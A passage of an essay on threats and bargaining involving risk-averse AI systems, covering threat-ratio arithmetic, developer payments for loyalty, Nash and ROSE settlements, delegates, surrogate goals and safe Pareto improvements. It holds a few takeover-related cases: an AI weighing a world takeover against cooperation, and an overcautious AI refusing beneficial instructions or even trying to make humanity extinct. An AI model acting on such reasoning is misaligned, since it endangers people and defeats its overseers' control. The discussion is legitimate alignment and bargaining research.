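Forethought's defense is that this AI cares almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. If there are already 394 blue paperclips when the 2,000 red ones appear, the loss is about 98 percent smaller. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of disaster unless the AI takes over the world, and that a takeover attempt would succeed half the time. If the AI rebels, the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If it cooperates, the chance stays at 20 percent, but it gets paid 51 percent of the time,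 so the chance of an unsoftened disaster is 9.8 percent. The softened disasters add the equivalent of another 0.2 percentage points, so cooperation is very slightly better.

Thornley and MacAskill's side applies the same reasoning to threats. What the AI mainly wants to avoid is a disaster that nothing softens, and this takes two things: the attacker must carry out the threat, and the attempt to soften the damage must fail. Write *T* for the chance that the attacker carries out the threat and *F* for the chance that softening fails. The AI gives in if

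*T*(refuse) × *F*(refuse) > *T*(obey) × *F*(obey),

which is the same as

*T*(refuse)/*T*(obey) > *F*(obey)/*F*(refuse).

The left side measures how strongly the attacker's behavior depends on what the AI does, and the right side measures the same for the developers, who control the payments that soften a disaster.

Suppose the attacker carries out the threat 20 percent of the time if the AI refuses and 5 percent of the time if it obeys. The developers reward loyalty, so their efforts to soften the disaster fail 10 percent of the time if the AI refuses and 90 percent of the time if it obeys. The chance of an unsoftened disaster is then 2 percent if the AI refuses and 4.5 percent if it obeys, so it refuses. Refusing makes the attacker 4 times as likely to carry out the threat, but obeying makes softening 9 times as likely to fail.

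If softening fails half the time whether the AI refuses or obeys, the chances are 10 percent after a refusal and 2.5 percent after obedience, and the AI gives in. The developers' ratio is now 1, so the attacker wins with any ratio above 1.

Only the ratios matter here, because a disaster this bad outweighs the AI's salary even at very low odds. If the attacker would carry out the threat only 20 times in a million after a refusal and 5 times in a million after obedience, its ratio is still 4, and the AI would respond in the same way. The AI therefore gets little protection from doubting that the attacker is serious, but a lot from doubting that the attacker would spare it for obeying.

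### Can the developers always soften the disaster?

The critic replies that payments cannot soften every disaster. If an attacker threatens to launch a million red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, the developers' payments will be useless whatever the AI has done, and their ratio is 1. To restore the balance, the developers would have to make an equally horrible threat, which no decent company would do.

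The mathematics supports the developers more than this suggests. With this utility function, a fixed number of blue paperclips reduces the utility lost in a disaster by the same proportion, however large the disaster is. If the AI has already turned $394 into blue paperclips, the loss from a million red ones is also about 98 percent smaller. The critic is right only if the attacker can destroy what the AI has bought or strike before it buys anything. This is an odd feature of the function, though, since few people would feel that 394 good things could make up for almost all of a million bad ones.

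Defenders of the proposal would have developers pay the AI extra when it reports a threat and can prove it. If a reported threat cuts the failure rate of softening from 50 percent to 10 percent, the developers' ratio rises from 1 to 5, enough to beat an attacker whose ratio is 4. The payment has to arrive while the AI can still use it, so this works better against slow extortion than against an ultimatum that expires in an hour.

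The developers could also make smaller threats of their own. They might send the AI many fake threats and commit to a tiny chance of making red paperclips whenever it obeyed one. Suppose 99 of every 100 threats are fake, the AI can't tell which, and obeying a fake one brings a 1 percent chance of a disaster as bad as the one in the real threat. Obeying any given threat then carries about a 1 percent chance of disaster, and refusing carries a 0.2 percent chance, so the AI refuses.

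Fake threats without that punishment would not be enough for this AI, because they would make a real attack less likely whether it refused or obeyed, and the attacker's ratio would stay at 4. They work better on the AI that fears only for its savings, because the developers can punish it by taking those away. Even some supporters of the idea doubt that developers would find the harsher version acceptable. A gentler option would be to keep the AI's deepest values secret, since an attacker has to know what the AI dreads to threaten it.

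Another objection concerns the AI's utility function. In a winner-takes-all war, resources may be worth nothing until there are enough to decide the outcome, and a great deal after that. An AI that expected such a war would not be risk-averse about resources below that threshold. The defenders accept this but think that even a fairly small chance of softening a defeat would make the AI cautious again.

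The exchange leaves the developers better placed against an outsider who sends an anonymous threat than against an attacker who reliably spares those that obey. If the attacker in the first example carried out its threat only 1 percent of the time after the AI obeyed, instead of 5 percent, its ratio would rise to 20 and the AI would give in despite the developers' efforts to reward loyalty.

### Threats to the people the AI protects

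So far the attacker has threatened the AI's own money or paperclips. A threat to release a plague endangers people instead, and an AI that is risk-averse about its own resources need not be risk-averse about human lives. Forethought compares the AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus scheme encourages bolder bets with the fund's money. Developers could likewise pay a risk-averse AI in a way that makes it defend people more firmly than it would defend its own money.

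Suppose an attacker threatens to release a plague unless the AI hands over control of a power grid. An AI that cares only about its salary has no reason of its own to give in. It will do whatever its developers pay it to do.

An AI that cares directly about human welfare, and is very risk-averse about it, is much easier to coerce. It would hand over the grid to avoid even a tiny chance of mass death. Forethought warns against building such an AI because it might refuse instructions that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. In an extreme case, it might try to make humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. An attacker who threatened torture instead of death could make it more likely to try this.

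Forethought prefers an AI whose basic goal is to follow instructions within firm rules. For such an AI, a catastrophe is an outcome in which the AI itself disobeys or breaks a rule in an especially serious way. If an attacker threatened to release a plague unless the AI handed over the grid, the plague would be the attacker's act, so the threat would give the AI no reason to hand over the grid against orders. The attacker would have to threaten something else, such as stealing the AI and retraining it to break its rules. That threat would work only if the AI counted the stolen copy's actions as its own.

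An attacker can coerce an obedient AI by threatening the people in charge of it. If officials would give up the grid to prevent a plague, they will order the AI to hand it over, and it will comply. The AI can resist a threat only as firmly as the people who instruct it, and they remain vulnerable (what Christiano calls human fragility) even if threats have no effect on the AI itself.

The ratio test also applies to people's safety if vaccines and shelters, rather than payments to the AI, soften the disaster. Paying the AI doesn't help someone who has caught the plague, but an AI that refuses and reports the threat gives people time to prepare. If the warning cuts the chance that their precautions fail from 90 percent to 10 percent, the numbers are the same as in the first example, and refusing is safer for people too. If no vaccine exists and nobody can reach shelter in time, the warning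 doesn't help, and obeying may well be safer.

### A defender that avoids large effects

An AI with a limited impact is cautious in another way. If *μ* = 2 in the formula from the background section, its ordinary work, with a score of 10 and an impact *R* of 1, is worth 8.

Suppose an attacker demands that this AI switch off a city's air defenses and threatens to bomb the city otherwise. Obeying is worth −6, because the AI fails at its job and has an impact of 3. Refusing carries a 20 percent chance of a bombing with an impact of 100. If *R* includes only what the AI does, it excludes the bombing, which is the attacker's act, so refusing is still worth 8. The attacker could raise the chance of bombing to 100 percent without changing the AI's decision.

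The threat cannot coerce the AI, because the AI's utility takes no account of the bombing. The AI would not retaliate either, because a counterattack with an impact of 50 would be worth −90, even with a perfect score for the job. An attacker who knows this has nothing to gain by threatening the AI but also nothing to fear from it, and may simply bomb the city or seize what it wants unless someone else deters the attack.

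The immunity also depends on how the designers assign responsibility. If *R* includes everything that follows from the AI's choice, a refusal adds an expected impact of 20 and is worth 10 − 2 × 21, or −32. Obeying is worth −16, given a 5 percent chance that the attacker bombs the city anyway, so the AI switches off the defenses.

Designers might instead compare the world with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This protects the AI from a demand to act, because refusing carries the same risk of bombing as doing nothing. But the attacker can threaten to bomb the city only if the AI interferes. Doing nothing then avoids the bombing, so any active defense counts as raising the risk, and the AI stands aside.

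Firm rules can also leave an AI open to coercion. A rule against handing over the grid protects it however frightening the threat is, but a rule against harming anyone might stop the AI from resisting an intruder, much as a car that always stops lets pedestrians walk in front of it.

### When coercion would work

An attacker can coerce a risk-averse AI only if the threat reaches it, targets something it counts as a loss, and involves stakes at which it is still risk-averse. The attacker must also make that loss depend more strongly on the AI's obedience than the developers make their own rewards and protection depend on its loyalty. An anonymous criminal would usually fail because the AI couldn't be sure that the threat was real or that obeying would end it.

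A government with missiles in range and a record of sparing those who give in would have a much better chance of coercing the AI. Its chance would be better still if it had broken into the developers' monitoring systems, because it could then monitor the AI's compliance as well as the developers could. If it threatened the developers' families or cities, it might not need to influence the AI at all.

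Attackers will probably try to coerce a cautious AI, since the rivals of the most restrained model in Payne's simulated crises learned to escalate against it. The AI has most to fear from an opponent that is willing to cause a disaster but disciplined enough to hold back when it gets what it wants. A more reckless attacker can be less effective. Suppose an attacker carries out its threat 40 percent of the time after a refusal, twice as often as the attacker in the first example, but loses control so easily that it also does so 20 percent of the time after obedience. It is more frightening, but it is only twice as likely to carry out its threat after refusal as after obedience, compared with four times as likely for the first attacker, so developers could counter it with weaker rewards for loyalty.

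## Policies for answering threats and unfair offers

Rewards for loyalty change what a threatened AI stands to lose. Its designers can also decide in advance how it will answer a threat, without changing its situation.

### Never giving in

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so making one is worthwhile only if the target is likely to comply. Suppose the attacker knows that the defender of the port will share it but will never hand over the whole. If the attacker demands the whole port, it must then either fight, which is worth −20, or make an embarrassing retreat. Sharing is worth 5, so the attacker shares. If the attacker knew that the defender always yields, it would demand everything and leave the defender with 0.

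The policy fails against opponents that don't respond to it. An attacker may have committed itself before it heard of the policy, or may be a machine that cannot understand it. An attacker that enjoys the harm is no easier to deter, because carrying out the threat costs it nothing. If such opponents make up a share *f* of all those the defender meets, never giving in is worth

5(1 − *f*) − 100*f*

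on average. This is better than always yielding only while *f* is below about 5 percent. A defender that would lose 1,000 in a fight can afford only about one such opponent in 200, while one that would lose 20 can afford one in five.

Supporters of the policy reply that exceptions would attract the opponents they were meant for. If the defender yielded to anyone who had already committed, attackers would hurry to commit first, which is how commitment races start. If it yielded to machines that cannot understand its policy, attackers would use such machines. This is a good reason to refuse when many future opponents are watching, but a weak one when the defender will face an attacker only once and that attacker really is committed.

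A cautious agent also has trouble making the policy believable. An attacker that knows the payoffs will expect the defender to compare 0 with −100 and yield when a real threat arrives. So the defender has to fix the policy beforehand and let opponents verify that nobody can change it during a crisis. Only announcing the policy would probably work no better than GPT-5.2's empty threats did in Payne's simulated crises.

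### A reputation for refusing

An agent that cannot prove its policy may be able to demonstrate it by refusing early threats. Reinhard Selten's chain-store game is the standard test of this idea. A chain has shops in many towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If a rival opens one, the chain can tolerate it or start a price war that hurts both. In the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), the chain gets 0 if it tolerates a rival, −1 if it fights, and more than 1 if the rival stays out. Suppose a rival gains 0.5 if the chain tolerates it and loses 0.5 if the chain fights.

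Selten showed that a chain store cannot deter later rivals by fighting the first few if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of towns, although the policy looks sensible. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will tolerate a rival, and the rival enters. A fight in the second-to-last town cannot change that, so the chain tolerates a rival there too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town.

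A little doubt about the chain reverses this result. Suppose rivals think there is a 10 percent chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain will then fight any early entrant, because tolerating one would reveal that it is ordinary. Rivals foresee this and stay out until the last three towns, even if there are a hundred. In the third-to-last town, an ordinary chain would fight only one time in three, so the rival there faces a 40 percent overall chance of a price war and enters. If rivals initially think there is only a one in a thousand chance that the chain enjoys price wars, they still stay out until the last nine towns.

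Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion and offer a possible example. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, it fought fierce price wars with Maxwell House. Milgrom and Roberts think the price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City.

Their model also implies a limit on how much an agent should pay for a reputation. Even if one fight would convince every later opponent, fighting pays only if it costs less than

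*s*/(1 − *s*)

times the gain from each opponent that stays away. Here *s* is the share of opponents that the reputation would deter, multiplied by the weight the agent gives each encounter relative to the one before.

Suppose the defender of the port expects an endless series of similar disputes and gives each one 99 percent of the weight of the last. It loses 100 by fighting and saves 5 by deterring an opponent, so the loss is 20 times the gain. If the reputation would deter everyone, fighting is worthwhile as long as the loss is less than 99 times the gain, as it is here. If 5 percent of opponents would attack anyway, the limit drops to about 16 times, and fighting is no longer worthwhile. For a defender that would lose 1,000, the loss is 200 times the gain, so building a reputation is never worthwhile at this discount rate. Such a defender could still benefit from a policy that opponents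 already believed, because it would not have to fight to prove it.

These figures also assume that the agent survives each fight. A chain can lose money in one town and carry on in the next, but a government may not get a second chance after a nuclear war. Refusing early threats therefore makes sense when the threats are small and recurring, such as ransom demands for stolen files.

Reputation also works best against a series of different opponents. When Kreps and Wilson modeled a single rival who kept returning, with each side unsure of the other's payoffs, the rival had a reputation to protect too. The contest became a game of chicken in which both sides might fight for a long time, and a cautious agent has no advantage in that game.

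### Refusing some of the time

Deterrence often requires less than a complete refusal. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a milder response. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both cooperate in every round and 8 if both defect in every round. One agent offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first agent 14 and the second 9.

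Accepting would leave the second agent better off than mutual defection. But if others knew it accepted such deals, they would offer it nothing better. Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share. The second agent could therefore accept a deal worth 10 to itself and 11 to its opponent. Under this rule, an opponent who honestly has a different idea of fairness still gets most of the benefits of cooperating, while one who is only pretending gains nothing. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalized this by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

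Yudkowsky later described a version that uses probabilities. Suppose a proposer offers to divide $10, the responder considers $5 fair, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. An offer of $4 would leave the proposer with $6. If the responder accepts that offer slightly less than five times in six, the proposer averages slightly less than $5 and would do better by offering an even split. In general, the responder should accept an unfair offer with a probability just below $5 divided by the amount the proposer would keep.

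| Offer | Chance of accepting, just under | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 |

A responder that refused every offer below $5 would get nothing in all four cases. One that accepted everything would get more from each offer, but proposers would soon make it only low offers. When the offer is $4, the policy accepts with a five-in-six chance, which costs a risk-neutral responder 67 cents on average. A responder with square-root utility values that chance of $4 at only $2.78, so it gives up $1.22.

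How often the responder must refuse also depends on the proposer's attitude to risk. If the proposer has square-root utility, the responder can accept $4 up to 91 percent of the time, because even a small chance of refusal deters such a proposer. The responder must refuse a risk-seeking proposer more often.

The same method works for threats. Suppose an attacker has bound itself to fight unless it gets the whole port. If the defender refuses with probability *r*, the attacker averages 10(1 − *r*) − 20*r*. This is less than the 5 it would get by sharing if *r* is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. The general threshold is

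(win − fair share)/(win − disaster),

measured in the attacker's utilities. If the attacker would lose 100 in a war, like the defender, refusing 5 percent of the time would be enough. If war were no worse for it than getting nothing, the defender would have to refuse half the time.

A defender that refuses 17 percent of the time loses about 17 on average, instead of 100, when threatened by an opponent that cannot be deterred. This policy beats always yielding as long as fewer than 23 percent of opponents are of this kind, compared with 5 percent for never giving in. For a defender that would lose 1,000, the limit is about 3 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for never giving in. Occasional refusal therefore suits a cautious agent much better than never giving in, although a one-in-six chance of war is still frightening.

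Deciding at random whether to yield is also a form of brinkmanship, so a cautious defender again has trouble being believed. Once threatened, the defender would rather yield than leave the outcome to chance, so the attacker must be able to confirm that the defender will draw at random and obey the result. Yudkowsky's example avoids this problem because the two agents can read each other's source code.

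The defender also needs to know how much a war would hurt the attacker, and the attacker has a reason to exaggerate that harm. If an attacker that would lose only 20 convinces the defender it would lose 100, the defender refuses about 5 percent of the time, and the attacker averages 8.6, well above its fair share. The attacker therefore wants to seem afraid of war, unlike players in most models of threats, who want to seem bold. A defender that cannot estimate the attacker's losses would have to refuse more often to be safe.

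Refusal has little effect if the opponent can easily try again elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller accepts an unfairly low price for its paperclips but sells only half as many, which does not penalize a buyer that can get the other half next door on the same terms. Automated extortion is an extreme case. If sending a threat costs a criminal $1 and a successful one brings in $1,000, targets must give in to fewer than one in a thousand threats to make the business unprofitable, which is almost the same as never giving in.

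In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. Suppose one agent thinks 12 each is fair, and the other thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself. The first then gets 11 and the second 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another commenter objected that the second agent would get 12 whatever it claimed, so if it took even slight pleasure in hurting the first, it could claim more without losing anything. A small penalty for unfair claims removes this incentive, but it would not stop an opponent that cared more about doing harm than about the penalty.

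### When the settlement rewards threats

All these policies depend on a view of what is fair, which Yudkowsky left open. Nash's answer changed once he allowed threats. His 1950 solution took the disagreement point as given, but in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) the players' threats determine it. Abreu and Pearce (2007) describe the model in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. Each side first picks the threat it will carry out if the talks fail, and the product rule then gives the settlement.

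Suppose the defender holds a port worth $10 million, both sides value money linearly, and the attacker gets a bomb that can destroy $1 billion of the defender's other property at no cost to the attacker. If talks fail, the attacker has nothing and the defender has a net loss of $990 million, counting the value of the port. The two sides split the gain from avoiding this equally, so the attacker gets $500 million. If using the bomb would cost the attacker $200 million, it would get $400 million. In this model, the attacker gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the attacker.

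Caution increases the amount a defender pays to avert a threat. If an attacker can destroy all of a defender's $100 at no cost to itself, the two are in effect bargaining over the whole $100. A risk-neutral defender pays $50 to prevent the loss, while a risk-averse defender with square-root utility pays $67.

The 1953 model's weakness is that players must carry out their threats if they disagree, even when they would rather not. In the 2007 paper, Abreu and Pearce show that much the same division can arise without that requirement when two parties keep affecting each other's payoffs as they negotiate and each has a tiny chance of being an obstinate type. A player can then secure almost all of the share the 1953 model predicts by demanding that share and carrying out its threat while it waits. Their later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015),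 likewise finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the interaction is repeated. Threat-based settlements are therefore a serious prediction of how bargainers with reputations behave, and anyone who wants a kinder rule has to explain why an attacker would accept it.

### Settlements that resist threats

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous Diffractor, objects that rules like Nash's reward people for inventing new ways to hurt each other. If a player becomes able to do something its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the player can collect $500 without doing it.

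Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options never reduces a player's payoff. In a game of chicken, a sensible driver swerves for someone whose car never had a steering wheel, but that doesn't mean the driver should swerve for someone who has a wheel and refuses to use it. Diffractor suggests taking a fallback seriously only if the opponent would want to carry it out after the talks failed. This works well for the $1 billion bomb if using it would leave the attacker even slightly worse off, because the attacker would then have no reason to set it off. It does not settle the port dispute itself, where the attacker taking the port and the defender keeping it are both equilibria.

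In 2022 Diffractor proposed a more complete rule called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". The rule supposes that a coin toss decides who moves first. The first mover chooses an action, assuming that the second will reply in its own interest, and pays the second just enough to choose the reply that is best for both combined. The second mover then proposes the best overall plan, guarantees the first mover what it could have extracted, and keeps the rest. Each side's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

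Under this rule, the attacker gains nothing from its bomb. Setting it off would reduce both the defender's payoff from replying selfishly and the two sides' combined payoff by $1 billion, so the attacker could extract nothing extra.

A conditional threat still works to some extent. Suppose the attacker can wire the bomb to go off unless the defender hands over the port. If the attacker moves first, it gets the port, and if it moves second, it gets nothing, so its ROSE value is $5 million. That value would be the same if the bomb could destroy only $100 million, because the attacker's gain depends on what it demands. A bigger bomb helps only if it can support a bigger demand.

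For a cautious agent, the rule can be better or worse than the Nash solution. When a cautious player with utility function *u* divides a sum *W* with a risk-neutral opponent, the ROSE rule gives it the amount *x* at which

[*u*(*W*) − *u*(*x*)]/*u*′(*x*) = *x*.

The left side is how far the cautious player falls short of its best possible result, converted into dollars, and the right side is the same shortfall for its opponent. A player with square-root utility gets $44 out of $100, compared with $33 under Nash's rule. But the player with exponential utility gets only $100 out of $1 million, less than the $921 it gets under Nash's rule. Although the rule doesn't take threats into account, it gives this player little because the player has so little interest in larger sums that its shortfall at $100 is small.

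A reckless opponent need not follow the ROSE rule. A defender could still use it to decide what is fair and then refuse worse offers often enough to make them unprofitable. But this would deter the opponent only if it believed the defender would refuse.

### Telling a threat from a refusal to trade

A policy against threats also needs a way to recognize them, and Diffractor's test for fallbacks suggests one. A warning is a threat if the other side would do the harmful thing only to influence the target, but it is just information about what the other side will do if that side would act the same way without gaining any concession.

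This test can easily go wrong in ordinary trade. A baker spends $1 on ingredients, bakes a loaf and refuses to sell it for 50 cents. The loaf is now worth nothing to the baker, who loses 50 cents by throwing it away, so the refusal looks like a threat. A customer who never gave in to threats might insist on paying one cent. But before baking, the baker had a good reason to refuse any price below $1. If customers applied the test only after the bread was baked, nobody would bake bread to sell. A sensible policy is to judge a refusal by the incentives each side had before either sank its costs.

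An opponent can also change what it wants. An attacker that came to enjoy war would pass the test, because it would fight even without a concession. A commenter on Diffractor's post pointed out that agents therefore have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining starts. A defender could respond by judging the attacker by its earlier preferences, if it knew what they were.

In the port dispute, both sides can claim to be resisting a threat. The attacker warns that it will fight unless it gets the port, and the defender warns that it will fight to keep it. Fighting is worse than yielding for either side, so both warnings are threats by the test. If both sides have a policy of never giving in, they go to war. To avoid this, they need a prior agreement about who is entitled to what, such as a recognized border.

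Even a clear rule is hard to apply if the defender sees the other side's actions imperfectly. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a player who claims resources and another who must accept or contest the claim without seeing its exact size. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though both know each other's preferences, and noisier observation makes it more likely. If the two interact repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees the evidence the responder acts on, but deterrence may be impossible when that evidence is private. For example, an AI defender that monitors a power grid may deter intruders better if they can learn what it detects, although this could also help them avoid detection.

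## Changing what a threat can achieve: delegates, surrogate goals and protection

A cautious agent can change the game instead of trying to make a policy of refusal believable. For example, it can let someone else negotiate or make sure that a refusal can't lead to disaster.

### Sending someone bolder

When a player with square-root utility divides $100 with a risk-neutral opponent, Nash's rule gives it $33. If the player, whom economists call the principal, sends a risk-neutral delegate instead, the two negotiators have the same attitude to risk and split the money equally, so the principal gets $50.

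Appointing a bold delegate works only if the opponent can see that the delegate is bold and that the principal cannot overrule it. Schelling mentions a messenger sent so far away that no new instructions could arrive before the deadline. AI negotiators are often much easier to overrule, and an opponent who knows that an agent will consult its user is in effect bargaining with the user. In an exchange from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an AI agent dividing $100 had permission to give up at most $42. The other side, which had already gone back on two tentative agreements, asked for $43. The agent consulted its user, who told it to insist on $42 once more but to accept $43 rather than risk no deal.

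An unobserved delegate may even hurt the side that appoints one. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an experiment in which one side proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. Proposers got more when they used a delegate. Responders got less when they used an unobserved delegate, because proposers expected delegates to be more willing to accept a low offer.

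A bold delegate also takes risks that the principal would refuse. Suppose the opponent offers $50, and the delegate could hold out for $60 with a 12 percent chance that the talks fail. A risk-neutral delegate takes this gamble, but the principal would rather have the $50, since 0.88 × √60 (6.82) is less than √50 (7.07). Sending the delegate is still worthwhile if it adds less than about 18 percentage points to the chance of failure. Beyond that, the principal would rather negotiate in person and take a sure $33.

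In Rasmusen's model, where toughness itself causes breakdowns, a less risk-averse delegate adds too much risk to be worth sending. If a strongly risk-averse player sent a nearly risk-neutral delegate to face a nearly risk-neutral opponent, the player's share of the pie in an agreement and the chance of breakdown would both rise from 37 to 50 percent. The player would get 25 percent of the pie on average, up from 23, but by its own utility function it would be worse off, because the bargain would be worth the same to it as a sure 12 percent, down from 15.

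Laboratory evidence supports the worry about breakdowns. In *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter and colleagues (2000) found that negotiations between agents were substantially less efficient than negotiations between the principals.

Developers could let a risk-neutral system negotiate on behalf of a risk-averse AI. But if they made the AI risk-averse to discourage it from rebelling, giving a risk-neutral system wide authority would bring back the risk of rebellion. The arrangement therefore suits narrow tasks, such as buying computing time.

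### When both sides send delegates or lie

Two players with square-root utility split $100 equally if they negotiate in person. If only one sends a risk-neutral delegate, that player gets $67. If both do, each gets $50 again, but the delegates are willing to take larger risks than the players were. In Rasmusen's model, if two strongly cautious principals both send bold delegates, each principal's average share falls from 41 percent of the pie to 25 percent.

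The result can be even worse when delegates also control what happens if the talks fail. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, models two nations negotiating over a shared benefit, such as lower carbon emissions. Each nation gains by appointing a delegate who cares less about emissions than it does. That delegate would cut emissions less if the talks failed, so the other side offers more to avoid failure. When both nations do this, they can end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. If each nation instead decides for itself what to do after a failure, neither does worse than without talks, although at least one does worse than if both had negotiated in person.

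A cautious player can also get the same effect as a bold delegate by lying about its own utility function. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that if players may claim any risk-averse utility function, and Nash's rule is applied to their claims, each does best to claim to be risk-neutral, and they divide money equally. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the analysis to several goods and to other bargaining solutions, including Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Sobel proved that any division the two players could reach if they had equal incomes and bought the goods at market prices, with neither allowed to buy more than the total supply, is also an equilibrium outcome of the game in which they lie.

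So caution need not be a disadvantage if it is private and negotiators accept each other's claims. But this result depends on a ban on claiming to love risk, which only an arbitrator could enforce. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removes the ban and assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything if the claims are too greedy for Nash's rule. In Gómez's example, again with one player who has square-root utility and one who is risk-neutral, the cautious player can get anything from 25 to 50 percent in equilibrium. The player who can be first to commit to a claim chooses the division. If the risk-neutral player can commit first, the cautious one gets 25 percent, less than the 33 percent it would get if both told the truth.

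### Surrogate goals

Another remedy is meant to reduce the harm done when an agent refuses to give in to a threat. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that others will direct their threats at something harmless to the people it serves. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats comes to care as much about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across as about staying alive. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead.

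*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a less exotic example. Alice wants Bob's business to leave a local market, and threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising if it stays. Bob has put an AI agent in charge of the decision and instructed it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is as likely to give in as it was to the advertising threat. If it refuses and she carries out the new threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

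Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in 60 percent of the time. If Alice always carries out her threat after a refusal, Bob loses an average of $580, with $180 coming from concessions and $400 from advertisements. With the surrogate goal, he loses only the $180. Alice has no reason to object, because she gets her way as often as before and spends the same amount when she doesn't.

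The surrogate goal does not reduce the $180, and Baumann says that the agent may still give away resources under threat. The surrogate goal therefore helps a very cautious agent least. If Bob's agent gives in 95 percent of the time, it reduces his average loss only from $335 to $285.

Once Alice threatens only to burn her own money, Bob would like his agent to stop giving in. But if Alice expected that, she would go back to threatening him with advertisements, so the agent has to keep making concessions over something Bob doesn't care about.

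### Persuading the threatener to switch

Alice must believe that the agent has the new goal. If she doesn't, she will threaten the advertisements, and Bob is no worse off than before. Baumann suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, because an agent that already has the goal would rather keep it secret. Developers could also build the goal into an AI from the start, and an opponent might be able to verify it there.

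The new threat should also require as many resources from the threatener as the old one. If it requires more, the threatener will keep using the old threat, and might even punish the agent for adopting the surrogate goal. If it requires fewer, the agent will receive more threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. An attacker that has already made a plague, for example, might find it cheaper to release it than to burn a large sum of money.

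Bob could give Alice a reason to switch by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising. But if she never learned about the surrogate goal, this change would only lead to more refusals and more hostile advertisements.

Surrogate goals also cannot deflect an attack that the attacker wants to make anyway. If the attacker could invade the port and keep it, burning money would not bring the same gain.

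### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements for players who send representatives and can jointly change the representatives' instructions.

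Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on chicken. The players commit to a rule for how they will act on what they write, then write "straight" or "swerve" on paper. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never normally choose this, because swerving is always better.

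| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs when they write it down |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "straight", the second concedes completely and the first pays the second 3 in return. If both write "straight", they crash only 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged and each should write down the move it would have made in the original game.

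The player who would have yielded therefore still yields, but gets 3 instead of 1. The highest risk of a clash that a player would accept rather than yield alone is also unchanged at 29 percent, which is (5 − 1)/(5 + 9) in the original game and (5 − 3)/(5 + 2) in the new one. The players can agree to the new game without settling who would have won the original, which each has a reason to lie about.

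Other versions take effect only after demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. For example, two states could bargain as usual and, if talks fail, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AI systems that have each locked in a demand for 60 percent of a resource. One form of renegotiation would leave each with at least the 40 percent it would have got by conceding to the other.

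However, agents may demand more once clashes do less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an agent will join such a scheme only if its opponent won't demand more as a result. Timing may matter too, because an agent that chooses its demands before adopting a surrogate goal does so when nothing it cares about is at risk. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example with a blanket ban on an AI changing its own values.

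The parties also have to choose among the available improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common and larger, but it also tended to give them more to disagree about. A cautious agent could well get the smaller share of these gains, for the same reasons it gets less in other negotiations.

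### A test with language models

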